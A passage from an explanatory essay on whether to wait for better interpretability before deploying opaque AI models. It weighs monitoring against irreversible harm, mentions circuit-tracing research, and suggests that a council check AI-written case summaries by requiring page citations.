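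The case for waiting is strongest where a failure would be irreversible. Monitoring can justify using an opaque screening model because staff can find a fault and withdraw the model within months, but it doesn't protect against a fault that does irreversible harm the first time it appears. If METR is right that July's models were too limited to do catastrophic harm, the case for waiting was weak for those models and will be stronger for their successors.

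The two sides also disagree about whether explanations will improve faster if companies keep building stronger models. Anthropic could develop circuit tracing on Claude because it had a strong model of its own. But Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all worked on models that anyone can download. Much of the research that would make waiting worthwhile therefore doesn't require anyone to release a stronger model, although findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones.

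A council choosing a summarising tool faces smaller stakes, and it can avoid much of the problem by using the tool where staff can check its output without knowing how the model produced it. It could require every sentence of a summary to cite a page of the file, so that a social worker can look it up. Checking these citations would expose invented facts but not omissions, so someone would still have to read the whole file for a random sample of families.
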